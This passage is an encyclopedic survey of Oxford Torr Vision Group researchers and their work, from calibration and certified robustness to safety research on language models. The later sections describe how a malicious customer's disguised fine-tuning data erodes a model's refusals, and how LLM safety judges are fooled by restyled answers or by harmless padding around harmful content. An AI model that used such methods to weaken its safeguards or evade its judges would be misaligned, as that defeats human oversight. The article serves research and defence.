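# Torr Vision Group researchers who moved into AI safety

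## The group and its research before language models

The Torr Vision Group is a machine learning research group in the Department of Engineering Science at the University of Oxford. It began in 2005 as the Brookes Vision Group at Oxford Brookes University and moved to the University of Oxford in 2013. Philip Torr leads the group. He completed his doctorate in Oxford's Robotics Research Group, spent six years at Microsoft Research and then took a chair at Oxford Brookes, according to *Philip Torr*, a profile by Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of his research. The group has around 25 to 30 people at any one time, according to the University of Oxford's *Computer Vision and Machine Learning* page. In November 2026, the group said it had at least 121 former members.

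The group originally worked on computer vision, the branch of computer science that gets machines to interpret images. It now lists two areas of work, AI for science and AI safety. It uses "AI safety" to mean the safe and reliable deployment of AI systems, which includes stopping large generative models from producing harmful content and keeping software agents from doing damage when they act for a user.

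Seven people stand out among those who took up safety work. Adel Bibi is a senior author on much of the group's research into mathematical guarantees for neural networks. Fazl Barez is a former postdoctoral researcher whom the group still lists as an associate member. Jindong Gu worked on the robustness of image models, and later on models that take in both images and text. Aleksandar Petrov was a DPhil (Oxford PhD) student and first author of a 2023 paper on combining classifiers. According to his CV, Francisco Eiras did his DPhil between 2020 and 2024 under Torr, Bibi and M. Pawan Kumar. Puneet Dokania is a senior researcher who also works in the car industry. Ameya Prabhu was a DPhil student in continual learning, the problem of training a network on new material without erasing what it learned before.

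"Member" here means anyone whom the group, the university or the person's own page lists as a current or former part of the group. Co-authors at other institutions don't count. "Moving into AI safety" means taking up research or a job whose stated aim is to keep AI systems from causing harm. Several of these people did so without changing employers.

Before moving into AI safety, several of these researchers studied how reliable image classifiers are. An image classifier is a network that assigns a label to a picture. They examined whether the network's confidence matches its accuracy, and whether a small change to the picture can change the label.

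### Calibration and the focal loss

A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and the highest of these is its confidence. In a well-calibrated network, 80% of the images labelled with a confidence of 0.8 have the right label. Large networks tend to be overconfident, which is a problem for any system that acts on their confidence.

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, including Dokania and Torr, tracked a standard image network, ResNet-50, through its training to find the cause of miscalibration. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, gives each example a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. This loss reaches zero only at p = 1, so even when the network labels every training image correctly, training can lower the loss further by enlarging the network's weights, which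 pushes the probabilities up. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, the average loss on unseen images started to climb after the 150th pass through the training data. The whole rise came from misclassified images, on which the network was becoming more confident in its wrong answers.

Their remedy was to swap cross-entropy for the focal loss, which Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues had introduced in 2017 for detecting objects in images:

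loss = −(1 − p)^g log p

The researcher chooses the exponent g, and focal loss with g = 0 is the same as cross-entropy. When the network is already confident on an example, with p = 0.9, the cross-entropy loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.105. With g = 3, the extra factor is 0.1 cubed, or 0.001, so the focal loss is about 0.000105. At p = 0.5, the focal loss with the same g is about 0.087. The confident example therefore counts for roughly one eight-hundredth as much as the uncertain one under focal loss, compared with about a seventh under cross-entropy.

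The weights are updated using the gradient of the loss, though, and focal loss shrinks the gradient a little less than it shrinks the loss itself. Mukhoti and colleagues proved that, in the last layer, the focal gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient times (1 − p)^g − g p (1 − p)^(g−1) log p. With g = 3, this factor is about 0.004 at p = 0.9, but it exceeds 1 when p is below about 0.25, so hard examples affect the weights more than they would under cross-entropy. From about g = 7, the gradient nearly vanishes while p is still around 0.5, and training stalls. Mukhoti and colleagues recommended using g = 5 for examples with p below 0.2 and g = 3 for the rest.

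They measured the gain by expected calibration error. They sorted the predictions into 15 bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the calibration error fell from 17.52% to 5.13% with g fixed at 3. The share of images it misclassified also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 22.75%.

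However, temperature scaling could already fix overconfidence with little computation. It divides the network's raw scores by a single number, chosen on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. The table gives the calibration error in percent with and without temperature scaling, for cross-entropy and for the focal loss with g = 3.

| Task and network | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Cross-entropy, rescaled | Focal loss, rescaled |
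|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.52 | 5.13 | 3.42 | 1.97 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.35 | 1.48 | 1.35 | 1.42 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.32 | 1.87 | 5.48 | 1.87 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text), CNN | 17.92 | 8.67 | 2.39 | 3.51 |
| Stanford Sentiment (text), Tree-LSTM | 7.37 | 16.05 | 2.62 | 1.78 |

Rescaling closes most of the gap between cross-entropy and the focal loss, and in two of the five rows cross-entropy ends up slightly better calibrated. With the two-level setting of g, the focal loss is better calibrated in all five rows after rescaling. On the sentiment task, the focal loss made calibration much worse before rescaling. The best temperature there was 0.5, which sharpens the probabilities, so the loss had overcorrected and left the network underconfident.

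The better argument for the focal loss is its performance on unfamiliar data, where temperature scaling is known to fail. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then tested whether the networks' uncertainty could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. On a scale where 50% is chance, a ResNet-110 scored 62% with cross-entropy and 97% with the focal loss. A Wide-ResNet already scored 97% with cross-entropy, so the benefit depends heavily on the network's architecture.

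### Certified robustness

Calibration describes how a network behaves on average, but an adversary looks for individual failures and can often make the network mislabel an image with a change too small for the eye to notice. Researchers developed training methods that resisted the attacks known at the time, and stronger attacks then broke many of them. Certification is meant to end this cycle by proving that no change within stated limits can alter the label.

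Former students of Torr were early to work on neural network verification. Pushmeet Kohli and M. Pawan Kumar, whom the group lists among its PhD graduates, co-wrote *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) with Torr. Kohli was by then at DeepMind, while Kumar, Torr and the first author, Rudy Bunel, were at Oxford. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions and the network is a linear function within each one. A verifier can use this structure to prove a property or find a counterexample. Bunel and colleagues brought the existing methods into one framework and built a shared set of test problems, but they acknowledged that the methods were still far from handling realistic networks.

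Kohli also co-wrote later papers on training networks that are easier to verify (2019) and on certifying smoothed classifiers (2020), so both his DeepMind post and his verification work are documented. There is less evidence for Kumar. Eiras's CV lists Kumar as being at Google DeepMind and includes papers from 2023 and 2024, written with Kumar and Bunel, on certifying networks that solve physics equations. These papers show that Kumar worked on certification, but not necessarily as part of his job at DeepMind. Bunel's verification research is also well documented, and the 2017 paper shows that he did it at Oxford.

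Exact verification ran out of road at networks of moderate size. Randomized smoothing gets past this by certifying a different object. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, who were not members of the group, worked out the guarantee that its members then built on. Take any classifier, add random Gaussian noise to the image many times over, and let the majority label be the answer. Call the spread of the noise s, and let pA be a lower bound on how often the noisy copies get the top label. With two classes, the majority label cannot change for any alteration of the image smaller than

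radius = s × Φ⁻¹(pA)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and size means straight-line distance between images as lists of pixel values. For s = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius about 0.64. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, that would allow an attacker to shift a thousand of them by about 0.02 each, or five steps on the usual scale of 255.

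The proof is based on the worst possible underlying classifier. Altering the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Among all classifiers that give the top label to a share pA of the original cloud, that share falls most for one with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift. In that case, the share after a shift of length d is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/s), which is above one half exactly when d is less than the radius. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier's internal structure, so it works for networks of any size.

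Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so researchers estimate it from samples, and the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. Adding more noise allows a larger certified radius but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with a thousand classes, Cohen and colleagues certified a correct label for 49% of images at radius 0.5, using a smoothed classifier that was right on 67% of unaltered images. At radius 3, they certified 12%, using one that was right on 44%. Certification guarantees only that the label won't change within the certified radius, so a wrong label can also be certified.

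Cohen and colleagues also proved that no region extending beyond the ball of their radius can be certified if the noise is spread equally in all directions and nothing is known about the classifier except the label frequencies. Doing better requires changing the noise, which Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, including Bibi, Dokania, Kumar and Torr, did in *ANCER* (2021). A journal version followed in 2022.

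A ball can extend only to the nearest point where the label changes, even if every other direction is safe much farther out. ANCER gives each pixel its own noise level, which turns the ball into an ellipsoid. In the two-class case, its half-width along each pixel is that pixel's noise level times Φ⁻¹(pA). If one pixel has a noise level of 0.5 and another 1.0, with pA still at 0.9, the half-widths are 0.64 and 1.28. A fixed ellipsoid would suit some images and fail badly on others, so ANCER fits one to each image. It searches for the noise levels that maximize the region's volume while keeping the ellipsoid at least as wide in its narrowest direction as the best ball for that image.

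Fitting the noise to each image, however, breaks the guarantee, which assumes the same smoothed classifier everywhere. Two neighbouring images may now have different noise and conflicting certificates. ANCER therefore stores the regions it has certified, and in the reported results it gave no answer whenever two of them overlapped. The running time grows with the number of stored regions, and the outcome can depend on the order in which the images arrive. Eiras and colleagues recommended it for offline uses where speed is not critical.

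They tested ANCER on networks that other researchers had designed for smoothing. For a fair comparison with methods that certify balls, they also scored ANCER by the largest ball that fits inside its ellipsoid. On CIFAR-10, with a network trained by Cohen's method, the share of images certified at radius 0.5 was 51% with fixed noise, 62% with a ball fitted to each image, and 77% with ANCER. On ImageNet, the same three figures were 56%, 59% and 70%. On a CIFAR-10 network trained by the MACER method, ANCER still certified the most images at radius 0.5, but at larger radii it certified fewer than even fixed noise did.

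The extra volume needs more careful interpretation than the extra radius. An attacker who can choose any change to the image will aim for the nearest boundary, and an ellipsoid that extends further in other directions doesn't help against that attack. Its shape does show which changes to an image are harmless.

In *Certifying Ensembles* (2023), Petrov, Eiras and colleagues, again including Bibi and Torr, asked whether averaging several robust classifiers gives a more robust one. The standard tool is the Lipschitz constant, which caps how fast a classifier's scores can change but does not capture the direction of the change. Petrov and colleagues replaced this number with the full set S of slopes that the scores can take, and called a function S-Lipschitz if no step changes it by more than the slopes in S allow for that step.

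One of their examples has a single input number, x = 2, and two classes, with the first ahead by 0.2. Both scores rise gently up to x = 3 and steeply after it, but the gap between them always closes by 0.2 per unit as x increases. A method that bounds the two scores separately must allow for the first rising gently while the second rises steeply, so it can certify only the range from 0.25 below the input to 0.17 above it. A method that uses the slopes of the difference can certify everything up to 1 above the input and everything below it.

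With this tool they showed that an ensemble can be robust to every change that any of its members withstands, and more. It can also be robust to no change at all, even if each member is robust on its own. For example, if one classifier scores "cat" above "dog" by some margin and another scores "dog" above "cat" by the same margin, their average is a tie, which the slightest change to the input can break. When all the members agree on the label, the ensemble's certified region cannot lie strictly inside the region they share. Averaging helps most when the members are not very robust to begin with.

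### Puneet Dokania and Five AI

The focal loss paper and ANCER both have roots in Five AI, a British developer of self-driving technology. Reliable confidence scores are useful to such a company because its cars act on a network's predictions. According to his CV, Jishnu Mukhoti began the calibration work as an intern there in 2018 and 2019, with Dokania as one of his two hosts. Eiras worked at Five AI as a research engineer before his DPhil, and extended randomized smoothing beyond ball-shaped regions during an internship in the summer of 2021. Schmidt Sciences lists Five AI among the companies that Torr founded or advised.

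Dokania came to Oxford through Kumar, one of Torr's students. Kumar and Nikos Paragios supervised his PhD on optimization methods for vision and ranking, which he did at INRIA and CentraleSupélec in France from October 2012 to March 2016. His papers with Torr start in 2017 and cover continual learning, network compression, robustness and calibration. In 2024 he also co-wrote a study of how safety fine-tuning changes a language model.

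Dokania described himself in February 2026 as a senior researcher in the Torr Vision Group and a global lead at Bosch, the German engineering company, where he builds foundation models for driving. These are large general-purpose models that use a car's sensor data to plan its path. Bosch became his employer by buying Five AI, a purchase that Zenzic, a British body for self-driving transport, dates to 2022. At Oxford he works mainly with DPhil students and postdocs on robustness, continual learning and efficient training.

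Reliability research did not necessarily lead his former students to a career in safety. Arslan Chaudhry, who worked on continual learning, joined DeepMind. Francesco Pinto, who worked on robustness, was at Google DeepMind by February 2026, and Pau de Jorge was at Naver Labs. Mukhoti, whose thesis was titled *Methods to Safely Scale Modern Neural Networks*, joined the founding team of Finster AI, which builds AI agents for financial decisions.

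### Ameya Prabhu's evidence sets

Prabhu, another student who worked with Dokania, went directly to the AI safety community. On 16 December 2021, nearly a year before ChatGPT's release, he posted a long essay on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make advanced AI do what people intend. He wrote it in the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs newcomers with mentors; his was the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. He estimated that he had spent 60 to 80 hours on the subject.

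Much alignment writing at the time reasoned about future systems from first principles. In *Evidence Sets*, Prabhu (2021) proposed starting instead from experimental findings about neural networks. Many different networks can fit the same training data, and an inductive bias is a tendency of training to arrive at some of them rather than others. An evidence set is a list of such tendencies, each with the papers behind it and a judgement on whether it is real and whether it will persist as models grow. Prabhu intended the list to test theories of inductive biases, since a complete theory would have to explain every item, and to test claims that a certain way of training would produce a safe model, since an item might prove such a claim wrong.

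Some of Prabhu's items came from the group's own research. He cited a paper by Amartya Sanyal, Dokania, Torr and Varun Kanade on networks that memorize wrongly labelled examples. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes leave some of those examples unlearned. Prabhu suggested that training might make unsafe outputs look like the same kind of noise, so that a robust model would not learn them. He was more sceptical about tools for reading a model's internal workings. In one experiment he described, researchers trained a language model on sentences with the words shuffled, and the standard probes still appeared to detect knowledge of syntax in it.

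The item he had labelled B1 drew criticism. It held that a single training step does not change a network's behaviour dramatically, so there was no need to worry about an advanced system jumping from one strategy to a completely different one. The writer Gwern objected at length. He argued that changing a few pixels slightly can turn "cat" into "dog", and that a training step can alter every parameter in the network, so he saw no reason to expect its effect to be small. He added that choices are all-or-nothing. If a model assigns two actions values of 0.4999999 and 0.5000001, the slightest adjustment can reverse which one it takes. He also pointed out that some networks are deliberately trained so that a small update produces very different behaviour.

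Prabhu replied that he was "certainly wrong on B1". He moved the claim to a section of mistakes at the end of the post and added an entry on grokking, in which some networks suddenly switch from memorizing their training examples to solving the task in general. He didn't accept every part of the objection. He thought a reversed choice between two nearly equal options was a weak case, and that the stronger claim would be that one step could move the probability of a terrible action from 0.9% to 51%, which he considered likely.

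Prabhu conceded less on catastrophic forgetting, the subject of his DPhil. Gwern had pointed to a paper suggesting that larger models forget less of their earlier training. Prabhu answered that the model in the paper's set-up receives a label showing which task each question belongs to, so one could avoid forgetting entirely by saving a separate copy of the model after every task. He argued that the realistic problem is learning a stream of new classes with little time to retrain, where a larger model is at a disadvantage because each update requires more computation.

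## The turn to language models, 2023 and 2024

In September 2023, The Alan Turing Institute (2023), the UK's national institute for data science and AI, sent a House of Lords committee a response on large language models. Its 27 contributors included three people connected with the group: Fazl Barez, Philip Torr and Aleksandar Petrov. Barez was then a PhD researcher at the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics and a visiting scholar at Oxford. The three were the only contributors listed without a post at the institute. The response doesn't attribute its sections to individuals, so it is not known what the three contributed.

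The government had proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, each applying a shared set of principles in its own sector. The contributors saw a gap in this plan because one language model can serve many sectors, so two regulators may both be responsible for a risk, or neither may be. They asked for a central body with clear powers to coordinate the regulators, and for a law to back the principles. They also suggested mandatory audits, in which developers would supply evidence that a system met set requirements and an outside body would check it. They considered a register of leading developers more feasible in the near term than licensing.

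They treated existential risk, which divided AI researchers that year, as worth considering but warned against letting it distract from bias, misinformation and malicious use. The government responded to the committee's final report on 2 May 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models* page.

In his thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), Petrov explained why his research had changed direction, dating the change to the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Researchers soon regarded image classification as largely solved, and many stopped training their own models and wrote prompts for commercial ones instead. Petrov, who had just worked on certification, wondered what would become of the mathematics and the research on robustness. He also observed that "safe AI" had once meant preventing harm to individuals and communities, but that the focus had moved to human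 extinction. His first paper on language models was about the older kind of harm.

### Unequal tokenizers

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. Developers usually build the list of possible tokens from pieces of text that appear frequently in a large collection. Languages that are rare in the collection get few tokens of their own, so the tokenizer breaks their words into small pieces.

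Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, measured the effect using 2,000 Wikipedia sentences that people had translated into 200 languages. They divided the number of tokens in each language by the number in English. The table gives this ratio for GPT-2, GPT-4, NLLB (a translation model trained on the same 200 languages) and ByT5 (a model that treats every byte as a token).

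| Language | GPT-2 | GPT-4 | NLLB | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 2.01 | 1.64 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 3.21 | 1.91 | 1.11 | 0.93 |
| Japanese | 3.00 | 2.30 | 1.01 | 1.27 |
| Bulgarian | 5.51 | 2.64 | 1.31 | 1.89 |
| Standard Arabic | 4.40 | 3.04 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| Shan | 18.76 | 15.05 | 1.94 | 3.94 |

The largest ratio was for Shan, a language of Myanmar. One Shan word for "you" consists of a consonant and three diacritics, and GPT-4's tokenizer splits it into nine tokens, compared with one for the English word. Working directly with bytes reduces the gap but does not close it, because the standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for each Shan consonant or diacritic.

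OpenAI charged by the token at the time, so these ratios were also price ratios. Processing a text in Shan, Dzongkha, Odia or Santali cost more than 12 times as much as processing it in English. The difference in speed was smaller. RoBERTa, an older model whose tokenizer is nearly the same as GPT-2's, took almost twice as long to process Shan as English. Models also have a maximum input length, which held less than a tenth as much text in Burmese or Dzongkha as in English. Petrov and colleagues warned that this could weaken automatic content moderation in such languages, which is the paper's closest link to safety as the group uses the term.

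They proposed building a separate tokenizer for each language and then merging the vocabularies, always adding the next token for whichever language was worst off. English speakers would lose little, since English text would need about 10% more tokens even with a third of GPT-4's vocabulary.

In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023), Ahia, Kumar and colleagues independently found similar cost differences. Other researchers have since built on both papers. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) describes a way to build vocabularies that also favours the worst-off language at each step. *TokEval* (2026), a toolkit for testing tokenizers in 31 languages, includes a measure of fairness, and *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) extends the audit to explanations of programming errors.

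### What a prefix can change

Petrov next studied how much a model's behaviour can be changed without changing its weights. One method, prefix-tuning, places learned vectors in front of the input at every attention layer, where a transformer moves information between positions in the text. An ordinary prompt is a special case in which the vectors must come from real words, so any limit on what prefixes can do also applies to prompts.

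Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derived such a limit from the attention formula. For each pair of positions i and j, the layer computes a positive score e_ij from their contents. The attention that i gives to j is that score as a share of the total:

A_ij = e_ij / (e_i1 + … + e_ip)

The output at position i is the weighted average t_i = A_i1 v_1 + … + A_ip v_p, where v_j is a vector computed from the content at j. Now add a prefix of one vector, with score e_i0 and value v_0. The scores between text positions stay the same, and the denominator gains one term. If the prefix receives a share a_i of the attention, then

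new A_ij = (1 − a_i) A_ij

new t_i = a_i v_0 + (1 − a_i) t_i

Suppose three words have scores of 6, 3 and 1, so they get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the attention. A prefix with a score of 10 takes half the attention and leaves them 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first word still gets twice as much as the second, and no prefix can change that ratio. The prefix just shrinks the layer's old output and adds a vector in a fixed direction, v_0. The text affects only how much of that vector the layer adds. Full fine-tuning can change the matrices that produce the scores, so it can reverse the words' ranking.

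A longer prefix offers more directions, but in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the attention within the prefix hardly varied with the input, so most of that freedom went unused.

They tested the limit on a tiny transformer that had learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. After full fine-tuning, the model could sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. It scored 0% with prefix-tuning because it kept attending to the smallest digits first.

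Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. Another small transformer had learned four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. It had no way to tell which task the user wanted, so it got each one right about a quarter of the time. A single prefix vector raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. A prefix of 12 vectors also taught a larger model to combine two known skills, sorting up and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. Prefix-tuning reached only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred.

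LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through a compact update to its weights, reached 92% on the counting task in a four-layer model. A prefix with exactly the same number of adjustable values scored 0%, so its small size doesn't explain the failure at counting.

The proof covers one attention layer with a fixed input. In a deep model, the vector added in one layer changes the next layer's input, and can therefore change the attention there. Petrov and colleagues showed that this indirect effect is more restricted than fine-tuning, but did not prove that the restriction rules out any particular task. In an early abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, they called prefixes "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, but by April 2024 they had changed this to "potentially less expressive".

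### How far a prompt can go

Petrov tried to complete the argument by finding two functions that no single transformer could compute, whatever the prompts. He wrote in his thesis that he "failed spectacularly". He then tried to prove the opposite and made quick progress.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, showed that a transformer with suitable fixed weights can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, given the right prefix. The prefix works as a lookup table in which each entry holds a sample point p_k and the target function's value there, f(p_k). The inputs and sample points lie on a sphere, where a larger dot product always means a shorter distance. For an input x, a single attention head gives each entry a weight proportional to exp(λ p_k·x) and outputs the weighted average of the stored values.

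With λ = 10 and a table of two entries, one exactly at x and the other 60 degrees away, the dot products are 1 and 0.5. The nearer entry therefore gets e⁵ (about 148) times the weight of the other and supplies over 99% of the answer. A larger λ makes the head more selective, and adding entries narrows the gaps between sample points, so the error can shrink towards zero while the model stays the same size. The construction needs T + 2 attention layers to handle functions on whole sequences of T inputs.

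This is consistent with the earlier limit, which concerns the attention that input positions give to one another. The lookup table works through the attention that inputs give to the prefix, which a prefix can control. In the constructed head, inputs give one another practically no attention. The earlier result also holds for any model weights, whereas the universal result requires weights chosen for the purpose. The sorting model had learned its weights from sorting, which would not have produced a general lookup mechanism.

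The proof also calls for an extremely long prefix. The theorem applies to spheres of dimension eight or more, and at dimension eight, halving the permitted error multiplies the prefix length in the bound by about 2³⁷⁸, a number with 114 digits. When researchers train the weights instead, the same halving typically multiplies the number of adjustable values by about 2⁸, or 256. Petrov and colleagues noted that a better proof might lower their bound.

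Petrov then proved similar results for recurrent models, which read a sequence step by step and carry a fixed-size memory forward. He wrote a small programming language that compiles into the weights of such a model, and used it to build models that a prompt can program. Other researchers have studied both the power and the limits of prompting. *Ask, and it shall be given*, presented at a 2025 conference, contains a proof that one fixed transformer can carry out any computation, given the right prompt. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treated prompting as supplying evidence to a model that has learned a range of tasks, and found limits that only changing the weights can overcome. Neither of Petrov's theorems establishes what a prompt can do to a commercial model, and he left open whether ordinary training ever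 produces a universal model.

### What safety training leaves in place

Petrov and colleagues concluded from their work on prefixes that current alignment methods "just mask the undesirable skills rather than removing them". They reasoned that if a prompt can't teach a model a new skill, then a prompt that gets harmful content out of a safety-trained model must be drawing on a skill the model already had. Their later theorem weakens this argument, since it describes transformers whose weights let a prompt teach them anything. The conclusion is still plausible for real models, which are unlikely to have such weights.

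More direct evidence came from *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), which Dokania and Torr co-wrote with Jain, Lubana and others. The paper examines what safety training changes inside a model. The team created artificial data in which every request combines a task with an object, much as "design a bicycle" and "design a bomb" share a task but differ in the object. They compared three kinds of safety training: showing the model examples of safe answers, training it on pairs of better and worse answers, and unlearning.

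All three made small changes to the weights that mainly affected unsafe requests. The changes moved the internal representations of these requests towards the null space of the weights, the directions that a layer maps to zero. The representations of safe requests changed little, so the two kinds of request formed separate clusters inside the model. Jain and colleagues found supporting evidence in two of Meta's language models, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. Such a small, targeted change looks more like a filter than a removal of knowledge, which fits the idea of a mask.

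Further training may undo a filter of this kind. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless instructions could make it more likely to answer harmful requests. The new examples train the model to comply, and few or none show it refusing.

Companies often fine-tune models on narrow tasks with definite right answers, such as multiple-choice questions. In *Do as I Do (Safely)* (2025), Eiras, Petrov and colleagues showed that a malicious customer could restructure almost any dataset for such a task so that it still looked innocent and taught the task, but made the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests. A provider that screens training data for harmful content could easily miss the change.

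Their defence was to mix safety examples into the customer's data. Other researchers had already tried adding harmful requests paired with refusals. Eiras and colleagues rewrote these examples to match the format and prompting style of the customer's task. If the task consists of multiple-choice questions, the harmful requests take that form too. Otherwise, a model could learn to refuse in one format and comply in another. The matched examples restored refusals more effectively and efficiently than existing methods, with similar task performance.

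This defence suits a company that runs fine-tuning as a service, because the company can add the safety examples itself. It offers no protection once people can download a model's weights, since anyone who wants to remove the refusals can leave those examples out.

### The dispute over open models

*Near to Mid-Term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, a 2024 paper with Eiras and Petrov as its first two authors and Bibi as a co-author, nevertheless argued in favour of releasing models openly. They wrote it when several governments were considering regulation and some leading AI companies were calling for tighter rules, which the authors feared would damage open development.

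Eiras and colleagues began with the word "open", which developers apply to very different kinds of release. One company may publish a model's weights but keep the training data secret, while another publishes the data and code as well. They therefore rated each component of a release on a scale from fully closed to fully open, and applied the scale to 40 language models. Rating the components separately lets researchers ask which one creates a given benefit or risk. For example, someone can remove a model's safeguards with only the downloaded weights, but may need the training data to trace a bias to its source.

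They argued for responsible open release in the near and medium term, combined with measures to reduce the risks. The Turing Institute's contributors had given one of the main reasons a year earlier, when they wrote that most research on the safety of language models relied on openly available models and could not have happened without them. For example, the group's own studies by Petrov on attention and Jain on safety training both required access to a model's internals. The contributors added that open models are easier to adapt to languages other than English.

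Elizabeth Seger and colleagues had made the opposing case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They accepted that open release had brought large net benefits for most software and most AI so far, but thought the risks of highly capable models that developers might soon build could be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. A developer can't recall weights after publishing them, and users can strip out safeguards. Seger and colleagues recommended that developers hold back such models, at least at first, and pursue the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving outside researchers and auditors controlled access.

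On safeguards, the Turing contributors had acknowledged that open models are at greater risk of being retrained on harmful data, and that a company can monitor the use of a closed model. But people had also repeatedly got around the safeguards of closed models, so the contributors judged neither approach inherently safer. That reply is weaker against the problem of recall, because a company that discovers a flaw in a closed model can correct or withdraw it for every user at once, while copies of an open model stay in circulation.

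The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Eiras and colleagues limited their case to the near and medium term, and Seger and colleagues limited theirs to models more capable than those of 2023. Both could be right if open release is beneficial up to some level of capability and too dangerous beyond it. The practical dispute is over where that level lies and who should decide that a model has reached it. On whether safeguards would survive release, Eiras and Dokania's findings on fine-tuning support Seger and colleagues.

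## Researchers who took posts elsewhere, 2024 to 2026

### Francisco Eiras and the safety judges

Eiras finished his DPhil in October 2024 and joined Dynamo AI a month later, according to his online CV as of August 2025. Dynamo AI is a startup that sells companies tools for making generative AI private, secure and compliant with rules. Eiras evaluates the safety and compliance of language models there. SCAI's *Francisco EIRAS* (2025), a Singapore government page dated 26 April 2025, also lists this post.

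A company that wants to measure how often its model complies with harmful requests may have to check thousands of answers, far too many for people to read. It therefore uses an LLM judge, a second language model that marks each answer as safe or unsafe. If the judge misses harmful answers, the model being tested looks safer than it is.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four openly available judges on 100 answers that people had labelled, half of them harmful and half harmless. Another language model rewrote every answer as a bullet-point list, as a formal news report and as a story. The rewriting was meant to leave the harmfulness unchanged, and new human labels matched the old ones in at least 99% of cases. A judge that changed its marks was therefore reacting almost entirely to style. The table shows how many of the 50 harmful answers each judge marked as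 safe.

| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The story style raised HarmBench's miss rate from 12% to 36%. HarmBench, ShieldGemma and WildGuard also flagged fewer harmless answers in that style, so they had become more lenient overall. LLaMA Guard became slightly stricter. With only 50 harmful answers, the smaller changes are uncertain, and WildGuard's increase in misses amounts to five answers.

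Eiras and his colleagues then attacked the judges by adding harmless text to the answers without removing the harmful content. Someone could fine-tune a model to add such text, much like the malicious customer in Eiras's Oxford research. With harmless text before and after each answer, WildGuard marked all 100 answers as safe, although it had been the most accurate judge on the originals. ShieldGemma missed 45 of the 50 harmful answers and LLaMA Guard missed 14. HarmBench still missed only six, but its miss rate reached 94% when the team appended a long enough harmless passage. Adding a request to mark the answer as safe had almost no effect on these four judges, though it worked on a general-purpose judge.

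A low rate of successful attacks in a safety evaluation can therefore mean either that the model resisted or that the judge missed successful attacks. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) studied 13 judges and found a different weakness. The judges could learn from new information in the prompt, but they seldom changed their verdicts when the prompt defined safety differently from their built-in definition. This matters to any company whose rules differ from those the judge learned in training.

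### Ameya Prabhu and shared mistakes

Prabhu went from Oxford to a postdoc at the Bethge Lab, part of the Tübingen AI Center in Germany. He was a core contributor to a paper on another problem with AI judges, which is that they may make the same mistakes as the models they judge. Shashwat Goel, the first author, conceived the project, and Prabhu helped throughout the experiments and with the writing.

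For *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) needed a way to measure how similar two models are. The rate at which two models agree is misleading on its own, because accurate models agree often even when they have nothing in common. If two models each get 90% of questions right and their mistakes are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. By chance, then, they are either both right or both wrong 82% of the time. For two independent models with 50% accuracy, the figure is 50%.

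An existing measure called error consistency corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two 90% models match on 91% of the questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. But error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if the models chose different wrong options. It also uses only each model's top answer, so a model that is 51% sure of an option counts the same as one that is 99% sure.

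Goel and his colleagues kept the formula but redefined both kinds of agreement. They called the result CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. For a multiple-choice question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products:

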